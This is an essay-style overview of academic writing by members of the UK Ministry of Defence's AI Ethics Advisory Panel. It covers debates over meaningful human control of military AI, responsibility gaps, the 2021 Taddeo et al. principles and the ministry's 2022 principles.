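# Academic writing on defence AI ethics by members of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel

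## The panel, its academic members and the debate of March 2021

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel is a group of officials and outside experts who advise the ministry on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It has met since March 2021. Several of the outside members are scholars who also publish on the questions the ministry brings to them, especially how much control people must keep over military AI and who is responsible for the harm it does. Some of this work predates the panel, but some came later, including an October 2021 paper on ethical principles for AI in national defence, which the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo wrote with three co-authors who did not sit on the panel. The ministry published five principles of its own in June 2022.

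### What the panel does

The Ministry of Defence set up the panel to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge". The panel has no power to make decisions, and the ministry does not count it as a formal board. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation helped to create it. Officials at the centre described this work in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), which carries the centre's later name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

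The panel's terms of reference made the Ministry of Defence's Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, its chair. Sir Stephen Lovegrove was Permanent Secretary at the time of the first meeting. The Second Permanent Secretary later took over as chair. In December 2025 the Chief Scientific Adviser stood in, and officials had not yet confirmed who would chair in future, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Outside members join by invitation and give about two hours a quarter. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team, writes their briefings and keeps the minutes.

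The terms also bar members from disclosing the panel's discussions beyond what the ministry has released, and from passing on its papers, though members can talk publicly about AI in defence in general. A scholar on the panel can therefore publish an argument about the control of weapons, but cannot reveal that she put it to officials in a meeting or how they replied.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy document that contains the five principles, Ministry of Defence officials wrote that the panel had by then met three times and had taken no part in the department's policies on AI safety or lethal autonomous weapon systems. Such weapons can select and attack targets without further human input, though definitions differ. Two of the panel's members had become well known through the debate over these weapons.

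Taddeo described her experience as a panel member in 2023, when she testified to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. The campaign group Drone Wars UK reported her evidence in *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023). She said members had so far received drafts and given feedback on them, in 90-minute meetings that "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. She thought the panel was a good step, but wanted another body alongside it with the power to veto or review operations. Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, asked whether any academics on the panel had research money from the ministry. Taddeo does, from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency. This funding makes it harder to tell who influenced whom, but it is no reason to dismiss her arguments, and her evidence to the Lords was hardly deferential.

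### The members who publish

Seven outside members write on defence AI ethics or on related law and engineering. Taddeo works at the Oxford Internet Institute and has held a Dstl ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. Peter Lee is professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth, and David Whetham is professor of ethics and the military profession at King's College London. Dapo Akande, an international lawyer, directed the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict when he joined the panel. His name was no longer on the list that the Ministry of Defence (2024) issued in January 2024. Gopal Ramchurn, of the University of Southampton, led a national research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems.

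Merel Ekelhof had been lead researcher on AI and autonomy at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). By 2021 she was on exchange at the US Department of Defense's Joint AI Center, and she attends the panel in a personal capacity. Richard Moyes, who is not an academic, co-founded and runs Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In March 2021 the panel also included senior officials, a general and people from industry, including Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and Darrell Jaya-Ratnam of the consultancy DIEM Analytics.

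### Responsibility, control and just war

A *responsibility gap* opens when an AI system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Suppose software labels a bus as an armoured vehicle and a commander orders a strike that kills the passengers. The commander relied on a system that had passed its tests. The engineers could not foresee the mistake because the software went on learning after they delivered it, and the operator had only a few seconds to check the label. Each of them has a decent excuse for their part in the deaths. In its 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence used the term for a gap between systems that make decisions or recommendations and the commanders responsible for them.

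*Meaningful human control* is more than nominal human control over a system. How much more is disputed. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, has published a hypothetical case that shows the difficulty. A drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and prompts its operators to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The human supervisor had a chance to refuse, but it was too short for a judgement and had no effect on what the drone did.

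*Just war theory* is the moral tradition that sets conditions for going to war and for conduct in it. Its rules of conduct include distinction (soldiers may attack combatants but not civilians), necessity (no more force than the military aim requires) and proportionality (the harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain). Software might perfectly locate an ammunition store beside a block of flats, but somebody still has to weigh the residents' deaths against the military gain, and the strike could be wrong because too many of them would die.

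International humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, has rules similar to these. The ministry lists that law's core principles as distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality. The overlap caused some trouble in March 2021 because officials had also put a principle called "humanity" first in their list of ethical principles.

### What Moyes and Ekelhof had argued

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. Moyes set out the case for it in a background paper for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2016. The paper (Article 36, 2016) started from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding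 the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. It concluded that there must be human control and that the control must be substantial. The word "meaningful" expresses this requirement without specifying how much control is enough. Some critics found the word vague. Moyes replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on what the control should consist of.

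The legal half of the argument is less familiar and probably stronger. Humanitarian law addresses people, not machines, and requires those who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether it is lawful. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but without some boundary in space and time, they would have nothing definite to judge. If a weapon patrolled a province for a week and picked its own targets, a state could call the whole week one attack and have a commander approve it once. Human judgement would diminish although nobody had openly broken a rule. Moyes argued that national reviews of new weapons would not catch the problem, because the weapon would have broadened the concept of an attack that the reviewers apply.

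Article 36 proposed four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human judgement, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability, both for the commander and for the wider system that builds and maintains the weapon.

In surroundings of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is therefore less predictable and less subject to human control. As the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has pointed out, the paper did not require direct human control of the weapon itself. But it left open how much of each element is enough, so it could be used to structure a negotiation but not to decide a hard case.

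In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argued that the analysis of human control should begin with how armed forces select and attack targets in practice. She gave a worked example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

The example is an ordinary mission with a crewed aircraft. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian harm, a recommended weapon, the aim point and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to within range, which is mostly a matter of navigation, and typically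 never sees the compound. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The bombs then steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis at any stage.

Ekelhof quoted Article 36's remark about the fire button and allowed that one could argue either way about whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. The pilot makes no informed judgement of the target, but does act in anticipation of a known effect on it. She thought whether the pilot had control was the wrong question, because control in a modern air force is spread across many people who work at different stages, and some of the critical decisions come before anyone has chosen a weapon. She called this "distributed control" and asked how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over its targeting decisions.

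This is a problem for any test that looks only at the operator and the trigger, since ordinary bombing by crewed aircraft might fail it. It is a weaker objection to Moyes, who had already treated control as the work of a wider system and accepted that the necessary information might come from many people. He argued, however, that this understanding must come together at some point where a person can make an informed judgement. He and Ekelhof disagree about whether there has to be such a point. Ekelhof found that discretion is scattered in practice, but that leaves open whether air forces ought to work that way once software takes over some of the stages. Her post also does not pursue the problem that the more people share control, the harder it becomes to identify who should answer for a bad strike.

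### The meetings of 1 and 26 March 2021

The panel's terms of reference ruled out publishing its minutes, so for more than two years outsiders could not read what it had discussed in its first month. Drone Wars UK obtained the minutes under the Freedom of Information Act and put them online in August 2023 with its *Military AI* (2023). A month later, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), officials told members that they wanted to publish minutes proactively. They have since done so routinely.

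The record of the first meeting, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), gives the speaker's initials for most remarks. After more than a year of consultation, officials had drafted five principles: humanity, accountability, explainability and understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. At the officials' request, the panel criticised the draft extensively.

Few liked the humanity principle. Taddeo thought its language could be risky because it was uncontroversial, since every use of AI must be humane, and could distract from the wide range of uses the principles were meant to cover. Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam found it unclear and objected to the overlap with humanitarian law. Ekelhof wanted it to include military necessity, but without borrowing the law's language. Akande, the lawyer, saw no harm in the shared vocabulary as long as the ministry's standards did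 not end up lower than the law's. Someone whose initials were not recorded proposed focusing instead on the justification for using or not using AI, given the military need. This would have changed the character of the principle, because a project team can fail to meet a duty to justify each use or refusal.

The draft principle on accountability also dealt with human control, and officials themselves wondered whether wording about "context-specific" levels of control diluted it. Taddeo objected that responsibility and accountability are different concepts, and that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. The minutes do not give her reasons, but an example shows the difference. A base commander may have to answer to her superiors for the failure of a supply system that she did not choose and could not have repaired. She is accountable, but few people would call her morally responsible.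 If a ministry treats the two concepts as the same, it can close an inquiry by naming an officer, even one who could not have prevented the failure.

The next points again lack initials, but they directly follow Taddeo's and may be hers. They were that appropriate human control leads to suitable levels of responsibility, that control is complex enough to deserve its own principle, and that transparency allows people to trace responsibility. Jaya-Ratnam observed that the armed forces already distinguish clearly between responsibility and accountability. Moyes said that accountability "should be decoupled from control". Ekelhof agreed that there should be two principles, but said that control might not be a relevant concept beyond weapons, because people already delegate or automate so much of it in all other tools.

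Moyes's remark seems inconsistent with his 2016 paper, which treated accountability as one element of control. He most likely did not want the naming of an accountable officer to be taken as proof that anyone had control. Ekelhof's doubt is harder to reconcile with her F-16 example, in which the important judgements, about the target and the civilians near it, were made before the weapon was used. Software that did this work would be a decision support system, which informs a human decision without taking it, and control over it would matter a great deal. She may have been thinking of healthcare and logistics. Later in the meeting, she said the ministry should explain where those uses fit in the principles.

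Moyes found the draft's notion of harm too narrow, while Ramchurn thought the same principle overemphasised bias, which often comes from bad data management. Lee wanted AI to enter service through the existing structures of rigorous testing. Ekelhof complained that the principles read as burdens on defence and should instead describe what makes AI effective and ethical. Moyes warned against the idea that lower ethical standards bring military advantage. Whetham attended, but no visible remark is attributed to him, and he missed the second meeting. King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) nevertheless credits him with helping to develop the principles, so the minutes may record little of what a member contributed.

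When the panel met again on 26 March, chaired by Dominic Wilson, the ministry's Director General for Security Policy, officials brought a revised draft that still placed control within the second principle and still included the humanity principle. In the minutes, also titled Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), officials no longer attached names to comments and phrased nearly all of them as open questions. Members discussed whether the text should explain the benefits of human control, and whether the humanity principle should put less weight on the unique respect owed to humans so that it could also cover environmental damage and battlefield effects that involve no physical force. They also asked whether the ministry might have an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI. The minutes do not show who raised which point, or whether Taddeo and Moyes raised theirs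 again.

Officials blacked out parts of both records. In the first meeting's record, they removed five whole remarks (two by Colosimo and one each by Ekelhof, Jaya-Ratnam and a general) and the end of a comment in which Taddeo said that the UK could show real leadership. At the second meeting, Wilson opened a discussion of how the principles might constrain the armed forces' freedom of action. Two of the four points recorded from that discussion are blacked out. One of the other two is a distinction between "hard ethics", which underpins law, and "soft ethics", which underpins norms and decisions.

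The panel's existence was not yet public at the time. On 1 March, Chris Moore-Bick, the official who presented the ministry's work, told members that the panel would be made public at a date still to be determined. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) show that on 7 October 2021 officials were still preparing to name the panellists in a forthcoming policy document. Taddeo and her co-authors published their own principles that same month.

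## October 2021: the paper on ethical principles for AI in national defence

In *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (2021), Taddeo, David McNeish, Alexander Blanchard and Elizabeth Edgar proposed five principles for military uses of AI that do not involve physical force. McNeish and Edgar worked at Dstl, which is part of the ministry, and Blanchard worked at the Alan Turing Institute. Dstl's ethics fellowship paid for Taddeo's and Blanchard's work, and the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser funded the underlying research through Dstl's autonomy programme.

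The journal *Philosophy & Technology* received the manuscript on 5 June 2021, ten weeks after the panel's second meeting, and published it on 13 October. The authors thank participants in a 2020 Dstl event for their questions, so the work had begun by then. According to a notice at the end, the paper is an overview of research that the ministry sponsored, and its contents should not be taken as the ministry's views or its current or future policy. The paper is therefore not evidence of what officials thought in 2021, although they may well have read it.

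### Sorting AI by purpose

The authors divided up the uses of AI by purpose, because the ethics depend mostly on what the armed forces want a program for. They also thought that purposes in defence are easy to identify and will outlast any particular technology. A catalogue of existing systems would soon be out of date, and principles for AI in general would be too vague to guide anyone. The authors decided against sorting systems by technical function because software is so easy to repurpose. For example, a program that finds weak points in a network can help its owner repair them or help an intruder get in.

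"Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence" distinguishes three categories of AI use in defence. *Sustainment and support* covers back-office work, logistics and the security of the military's own networks. *Adversarial and non-kinetic* uses act against an opponent without physical force, mostly in cyberspace, and include repelling and launching attacks. *Adversarial and kinetic* uses are for combat, and range from software that helps identify targets to lethal autonomous weapons.

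Each category of use adds ethical requirements to those of the previous one. Support uses must be transparent and respect human autonomy, because even office software can do harm. For example, a security system that recognises staff by how they move a mouse also keeps them under surveillance. Adversarial uses in cyberspace must also meet other requirements, such as meaningful control and safeguards against escalation, because an opponent may respond to an aggressive automated attack with a stronger one and eventually with physical force. In combat, a system would also have to distinguish combatants from armed civilians and recognise a surrender. The authors doubted that the AI of 2021 could interpret context well enough to do so.

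The paper's five principles cover only support and non-kinetic adversarial uses of AI. Its authors left combat, the most ethically troubling category, to a second stage of their research and called the principles a first building block for a wider framework.

The line between support and combat is blurred. The authors class drones that film reconnaissance video as support, although commanders can use the footage to choose targets. Under support, they also discuss software that combines satellite and sensor data when officials have only minutes to decide whether a missile launch is a threat. This software applies no force, but a mistake in it could start a war. Taddeo's later conference slides, *Charting new waters*, still list intelligence under support and tactical decisions under combat. Although reconnaissance is the hardest activity to classify, *Ethical Considerations for the Military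 Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) adopts the scheme for it and praises the way the scheme fits ethical principles to the purpose of a military action.

### The American principles

When the authors wrote the paper, they knew of only one set of AI principles from a defence institution, the US Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Department of Defense. The board's principles were that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. GovTech Review reported in *US DOD adopts ethical principles for AI* that the department had adopted them.

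Taddeo and colleagues approved of the demand for reliability, which requires testing throughout a system's life. They had reservations about the principle that people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" over AI and remain responsible for it, because they found "appropriate" vague, especially when a system is opaque or unpredictable. The board's supporting document sets out three levels of responsibility: design, purchase and testing; command and operation; and redress after hostilities. Since investigators can trace most unintended behaviour to a design decision, Taddeo and colleagues feared that blame would fall mainly on developers and that commanders would feel less responsible for how they used the system.

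The board had avoided the word "fairness" because the department seeks an unfair advantage over its adversaries. The authors thought this misleading. An army can outmatch its enemy without acting unjustly, and just war theory still limits what it may do with its advantage. They also found that traceability, which lets experts reconstruct how a system reached a result, is only a partial remedy when the system is opaque. The board asked for a way to switch off systems that misbehave, but it did not specify who should exercise control, how they should do so, or how much control is the ethical minimum. It also left out people's freedom to dissent from a machine's recommendation.

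The complaint about "appropriate" is fair, but it partly applies to the authors too. They chose "meaningful", the Article 36 term that had attracted the same criticism, and they cited without objection a proposal that control should also be "appropriate", so as not to impair a system's performance. They did try to improve on the board by defining a minimum.

### The five principles

The authors' own principles are these:

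1. *Justified and overridable uses.* Defence institutions must justify both using AI and declining to use it, and must be able to reverse the decision.
2. *Just and transparent systems and processes.* AI must not discriminate unduly or lead to breaches of just war theory, and auditors must be able to find out how a bad result came about.
3. *Human moral responsibility.* Only humans are morally responsible for the outcomes of AI systems.
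4. *Meaningful human control.* People must be able to spot mistakes promptly and intervene, or deactivate the system, in time.
5. *Reliable AI systems.* Defence institutions must monitor a system throughout its use as well as testing it beforehand, because it goes on learning and small changes in its inputs can badly degrade its results.

The first principle resembles the unattributed suggestion in the panel's March minutes about justifying the use or non-use of AI. The separation of responsibility from control also resembles a point from that meeting. Taddeo may have brought both ideas to the panel or picked up one of them there.

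The first principle requires offensive cyber operations to respect the core principles of humanitarian law. Proportionality is awkward to apply because an officer would have to weigh a military gain against the loss of data or services, and the rules of war developed with physical destruction in mind. The authors say that extending the rules to cover such losses is complex but possible, and they leave the task to others.

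Under the second principle, they ask for independent committees to examine the ministry's suppliers. These committees could work in private for security reasons but should be accountable to the public for their assessments. The panel was not such a committee, because a civil servant chaired it and its minutes were unpublished at the time.

### The chain of command and the network

Taddeo and colleagues describe two ways of assigning responsibility where a gap might otherwise open, and regard them as complementary.

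The *linear approach* follows the chain of command. Those who decide to use the system are responsible for its unwanted consequences, whether these come from a bad decision, a technical failure or unpredictable behaviour. This is fair only if they know how the system works in the setting where it will be used, how robust it is, how much control it requires, what could happen if it fails, and that it may produce results nobody predicted. The armed forces therefore have to train both the people who decide to deploy AI and the people who operate it. An officer who then decides to use the system knowingly accepts the risk and takes responsibility for it.

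The *radial approach* deals with harm that nobody intended and that results from a combination of innocent actions. It comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who, like Taddeo, was at the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) points out that if Alice means to do *a*, Bob means to do *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that they meant to cause *C*. If people are responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for *C*, however terrible it is.

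Floridi's solution is to start from the harm and work backwards. He borrows the idea from the training of artificial neural networks, in which a program uses the error in the output to adjust the connections that produced it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents whose actions caused it.
3. Treat each of these agents, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
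4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat the process until the outcome is acceptable.

The third step resembles *strict liability* in law. The operator of a nuclear plant, for instance, is liable for damage from the plant even after taking every care. A claimant has to show the harm and its cause, but not carelessness or intent.

Two Dutch court cases illustrate how flexible Floridi wants the rule to be. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined them, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were entirely responsible, since each could easily have put things right. On one river, the law allows three boats to moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the same court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have had much more trouble moving. Floridi therefore treats full responsibility as a starting point. Agents can escape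 it by showing that they were not involved, and he allows responsibility to be divided in proportion to people's ability to avoid the harm. He also wants everyone to know the rule in advance, so they can restrain themselves and each other.

Taddeo and colleagues present a starker version, in which all agents in the network are "maximally responsible" for the outcome. They mention neither exemptions nor advance notice. They accept that an AI system can be a moral agent, in the sense that its actions can be good or bad, but hold that only humans can be responsible for those actions. The idea of moral agency without responsibility goes back to Floridi and J. W. Sanders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, critics object that talk of artificial moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. This criticism has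 less force against the 2021 paper, because its third principle keeps attention on those people.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a military base has an AI system that can disable computers from which an attack seems to come. During routine maintenance, a telephone company reroutes its traffic. The system mistakes the unfamiliar surge for an attack and disables several of the company's routers, and a town loses its emergency line. The developers had run every test in the contract, and the tests were good. The commander who approved the system had read a warning that it might misread unfamiliar traffic, and had reasonably judged the risk small. The operator notices the mistake and stops the system within a minute, but the line stays down for two hours while the company restarts its routers.

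On the linear approach, the commander is responsible because she knew of the risk and accepted it. If nobody had known of the risk and the test report had contained no warning, she would have lacked adequate information. Holding her responsible would then be unfair, and the linear approach would not identify anyone else as responsible. The case is more awkward if the report had merely noted that learning systems can behave unpredictably. The authors would presumably still hold her responsible, since they want decision-makers to be aware of this. But the same note would apply to almost any AI system, and she would learn very little from it about the risk she was taking.

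Under the radial approach, the developers, the commander and the operator are all fully responsible. The telephone company is too, by Floridi's causal test. The approach focuses on what each of them could change. The developers could add rerouted traffic to their tests, the company could announce its maintenance, and the commander could require human approval before the system disables anything outside the base. An inquiry into the commander's decision alone might never have examined the company's maintenance schedule.

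Still, it is strange to hold a company fully responsible for an attack on its own routers. Floridi's version could release the company from responsibility, as the Dutch court released the first three boats, but the version in the 2021 paper has no provision for this.

### Dilution and unfairness

If everyone is fully responsible, each person may feel hardly responsible at all. Floridi recognised the danger that "distributed" responsibility becomes "diffused" and belongs to nobody. He expected his rule to have the opposite effect, reasoning that the more people have to answer for a harm, the more likely some of them are to call for caution. He supported this prediction with examples rather than data.

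Logically, responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. If two assassins simultaneously fire shots that would each have been fatal, neither can use the other's shot as an excuse. But Kiener also saw a practical dilemma. When a great many people are responsible, nobody has the means to hold them all to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. A ministry could question everyone involved in the telephone case, but hardly everyone who contributed to a system built by thousands of people across several companies. It would probably rely on the chain of command instead.

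Kiener does not discuss Floridi, and he uses "responsibility" in a milder sense, to mean an obligation to explain oneself to those one has harmed, even without fault. He attributes it to people who helped to cause a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The second condition would be a useful addition to the radial approach. It would cover the developers, the commander and the operator, but probably not the telephone company, which had no duty to guard against the mistakes of military software.

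The charge of unfairness is more serious, because the operator did her job perfectly and still bears full responsibility for the loss of the emergency line. Floridi concedes that some tragic cases will be unfair, because people will be responsible for what they could not have prevented. He replies that in other cases people know the rule beforehand, and that its purpose is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. Taddeo and colleagues defend the rule in the same way, as a feedback mechanism meant to encourage everyone in the network to improve its results.

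This defence is only partly convincing. The cyclists in Floridi's example have to pay a fine, which is a punishment. According to the 2021 paper, the approach becomes quite effective when responsibility affects people's reputations, but for an officer who hopes for promotion, a damaged reputation is also a punishment. The public may not separate responsibility from blame either. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which participants were willing to hold people responsible for harm that AI systems caused while those people were in charge.

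The problem is worse for people of low rank. Floridi admits in a footnote that a successful executive can challenge a boss's immoral proposal, or resign over it, more easily than a young employee can. A junior soldier has even less freedom to leave. Floridi also worries that his rule could make people too cautious, and suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks.

One could instead accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a blog post from the Uehiro Centre, an Oxford ethics institute, takes this view of accidents that no rational agent could have foreseen. It treats them as morally like any other unforeseeable malfunction of military equipment. This would spare the operator blame, but someone in the town who could not call an ambulance might reasonably expect an explanation, and Kiener's obligation to explain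 would at least give them one.

Part of the trouble is that "responsibility" covers several things. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) criticises collective accounts for treating it as one. A company might compensate the victims while a commander's career suffers and someone else faces criminal liability. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The radial approach helps most with active responsibility, because it gives people a reason to prevent the next failure. It does not identify a culprit or settle who should compensate the town. The October 2021 paper calls for redress alongside its principles but does not work out how to provide it.

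### How much control is enough

Taddeo and colleagues derive the need for control from human responsibility. They extend this need beyond weapons, because any military system may encounter situations that its designers did not anticipate. The form of control can vary with the setting, but they insist on a minimum level, below which control becomes irrelevant.

The minimal version requires a human on the loop, a person who supervises the system as it acts. This person must understand how the system works and what its actions imply, and be able to "unplug" it effectively and in time. In the maximal version, the people in charge combine technical, legal and ethical training, so that letting the system run is an informed decision. The two versions differ mainly in what people know, since both give them nearly the same physical control over the system.

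Both versions exclude "fire and forget" uses, in which someone activates a system and then leaves it to itself. This has consequences in cyberspace. The authors mention DeepLocker, an IBM prototype of malware that disguises itself until a neural network recognises the intended target. An armed force that released something similar into an enemy's network could easily lose contact with it and be unable to switch it off. The principle seems to forbid such a release, even if the malware hit only its intended target.

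Automated defence is a harder case. The operator at the imaginary base understood her system and stopped it within a minute, but the town still lost its emergency line. If "in time" means before any harm occurs, the minimal version rules out much of automated cyber defence, which is attractive largely because it is faster than people. If it means soon afterwards, a supervisor can meet the standard without preventing any harm. The authors do not choose between these readings, so their own principles only partly supply the minimum they found missing from the American ones.

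## 2022 and 2023: the ministry's principles, and who answers for autonomous weapons

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published its own five ethical principles as an annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. They overlap a good deal with the principles in the 2021 paper by Taddeo and colleagues. That paper left combat uses for later work, but the ministry's principles apply to every military use of AI, including weapons.

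| 2021 paper | Nearest of the 2022 principles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Justified and overridable uses | Human-centricity | The ministry treats the choice to use AI as an ethical one, but its principles do not ask for a way to reverse it |
| Just and transparent systems and processes | Understanding; bias and harm mitigation | The ministry accepts an audit of a system's outputs alone; the paper also wants independent committees to examine suppliers |
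| Human moral responsibility | Responsibility | Little practical difference |
| Meaningful human control | Responsibility | The ministry has no separate principle of control and no minimum level |
| Reliable AI systems | Reliability | Little difference; both require checks throughout a system's life |

Officials at the Ministry of Defence wrote that humans are "unique moral agents" and must always be responsible for the ethical use of AI. Taddeo and colleagues might dispute the word "unique", since they accept that software can be a moral agent in a thin sense, but they reach the same practical conclusion. The ministry gives more detail about who is responsible for what, saying that somebody must own the risk for each element of a system from development to decommissioning, and that suppliers may bear some of the responsibility. This is closer to the linear approach than to the radial one,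 because it defines people's shares of responsibility in advance.

The main disagreement is about control. The ministry's principle of responsibility requires project teams to explain how people will exercise control and what its limits are, and the level of control can vary with the context. The closest thing to a threshold is a rule that *duty holders*, the people who formally take on the risk, should not accept responsibility unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". The rule is sensible, but it lets duty holders judge how much control is enough, so a confident officer could accept responsibility for a system that a cautious one would refuse, and both would be following the rule.

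### A ship under attack

For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervising the weapon as it acts, or controlling it beforehand by setting its operational parameters. Officials thought constant supervision would sometimes be an unnecessary constraint. In their example, a ship defending itself against hypersonic weapons may have to detect a threat and open fire faster than a person could react.

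Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level. If a ship's radar detects one 25 kilometres away, the crew has about fifteen seconds to stop it, including the interceptor's flight time. If the captain switches the defence on as the ship enters dangerous waters and restricts it to very fast objects approaching from one direction, this may be enough control on the ministry's account, even if nobody watches the screen afterwards.

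The minimal control in the 2021 paper requires a supervisor who understands the system and can unplug it in time. An officer at the screen could shut the defence down after a first bad shot but probably could not prevent that shot. Whether the ship complied would therefore depend on what "in time" means, which the paper does not define. With nobody at the screen, the ship would fail the test under any reading.

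Strictly speaking, the two documents do not contradict each other here, because the paper's principles do not cover the use of physical force. But officials also said of AI systems in general that people can have satisfactory control without always supervising in real time. Both documents cover cyber operations, and they conflict directly there. An armed force could configure a program to disable attacking computers, limit what it may affect, and leave it running overnight. The ministry's policy could allow this if the duty holder is satisfied. Taddeo and colleagues would rule it out as "fire and forget".

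The ministry has a point, because a supervisor who cannot react in time adds little except someone for an inquiry to hold responsible. The captain's limits on speed and direction probably protect a passing airliner better than a tired officer at a screen would. But they protect it only if she has foreseen what might fall within them, and a supervisor is most useful when something unforeseen happens.

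The panel had no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons and first discussed it on 5 July 2022, after its publication. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022), members noted the "subtle change of focus" to context-appropriate human involvement. They thought "bounded autonomy" would ease concerns about systems that adapt as they operate. One member found the UK's position on lethal autonomous weapons cautious and therefore not world-leading.

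### Evidence of influence

Officials credited the panel with a "crucial role" in developing the principles. The best evidence is how the text changed after March 2021. The draft principle of humanity, which few panellists had liked, became human-centricity. It now takes account of military necessity, as Ekelhof had wanted, and of environmental effects, which members had raised at the second meeting. The draft principle of accountability became responsibility, which ensures accountability in the new version. This fits Taddeo's objection to treating the two as the same.

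Taddeo's later account also suggests that feedback on the draft influenced its wording. In her evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 27 April 2023, published in the transcript *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, she described her own feedback as very specific, for example about using some words rather than others. She thought officials had taken the panel's feedback very seriously.

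It is harder to show that the 2021 paper had any effect. Taddeo's remarks to the panel match it, but the paper does not mention the panel. Over more than 18 months, the ministry consulted more than 100 experts through interviews, workshops and tests on hypothetical cases, and any of these experts could have made the same points. Two of the paper's authors worked at Dstl, so its ideas could also have reached officials without the panel. The ministry's draft already had five principles when the panel first met, so the number of principles does not show that the paper had an effect.

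The ministry's draft may also have influenced some of the paper's ideas, although the research had begun by 2020. Taddeo had read the draft three months before the journal received the manuscript, and the panel's confidentiality rules would have prevented her from citing it.

The 2022 principles omit the paper's most distinctive proposals on control. They do not make control a separate principle, set a minimum level of it, or require that people be able to reverse a decision to use AI. Panel members had suggested a separate principle of control in March 2021, so officials had heard that proposal and decided against it. The record supports the claim that the panel, probably including Taddeo, improved the wording, but it does not show that the paper shaped the policy.

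### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard turned to autonomous weapons in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems—a Moral Gambit* (2022), again with funding from Dstl. They asked who could fairly take the blame when such a weapon does something that nobody intended or foresaw.

On the traditional view, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they meant to bring it about, their action caused it, they understood what might follow, and they could have chosen otherwise. Autonomous weapons are unpredictable, which makes the first three conditions hard to meet.

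Part of this unpredictability is technical. Changes too small for a person to see can make a program misclassify an image with great confidence, and nobody could test every possible change. The rest comes from the system's surroundings. A drone that maps a network of tunnels may work flawlessly, but its operators cannot know in advance exactly what it will do because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Both problems can arise even when the designers have been careful, and more testing would reduce them but not remove them.

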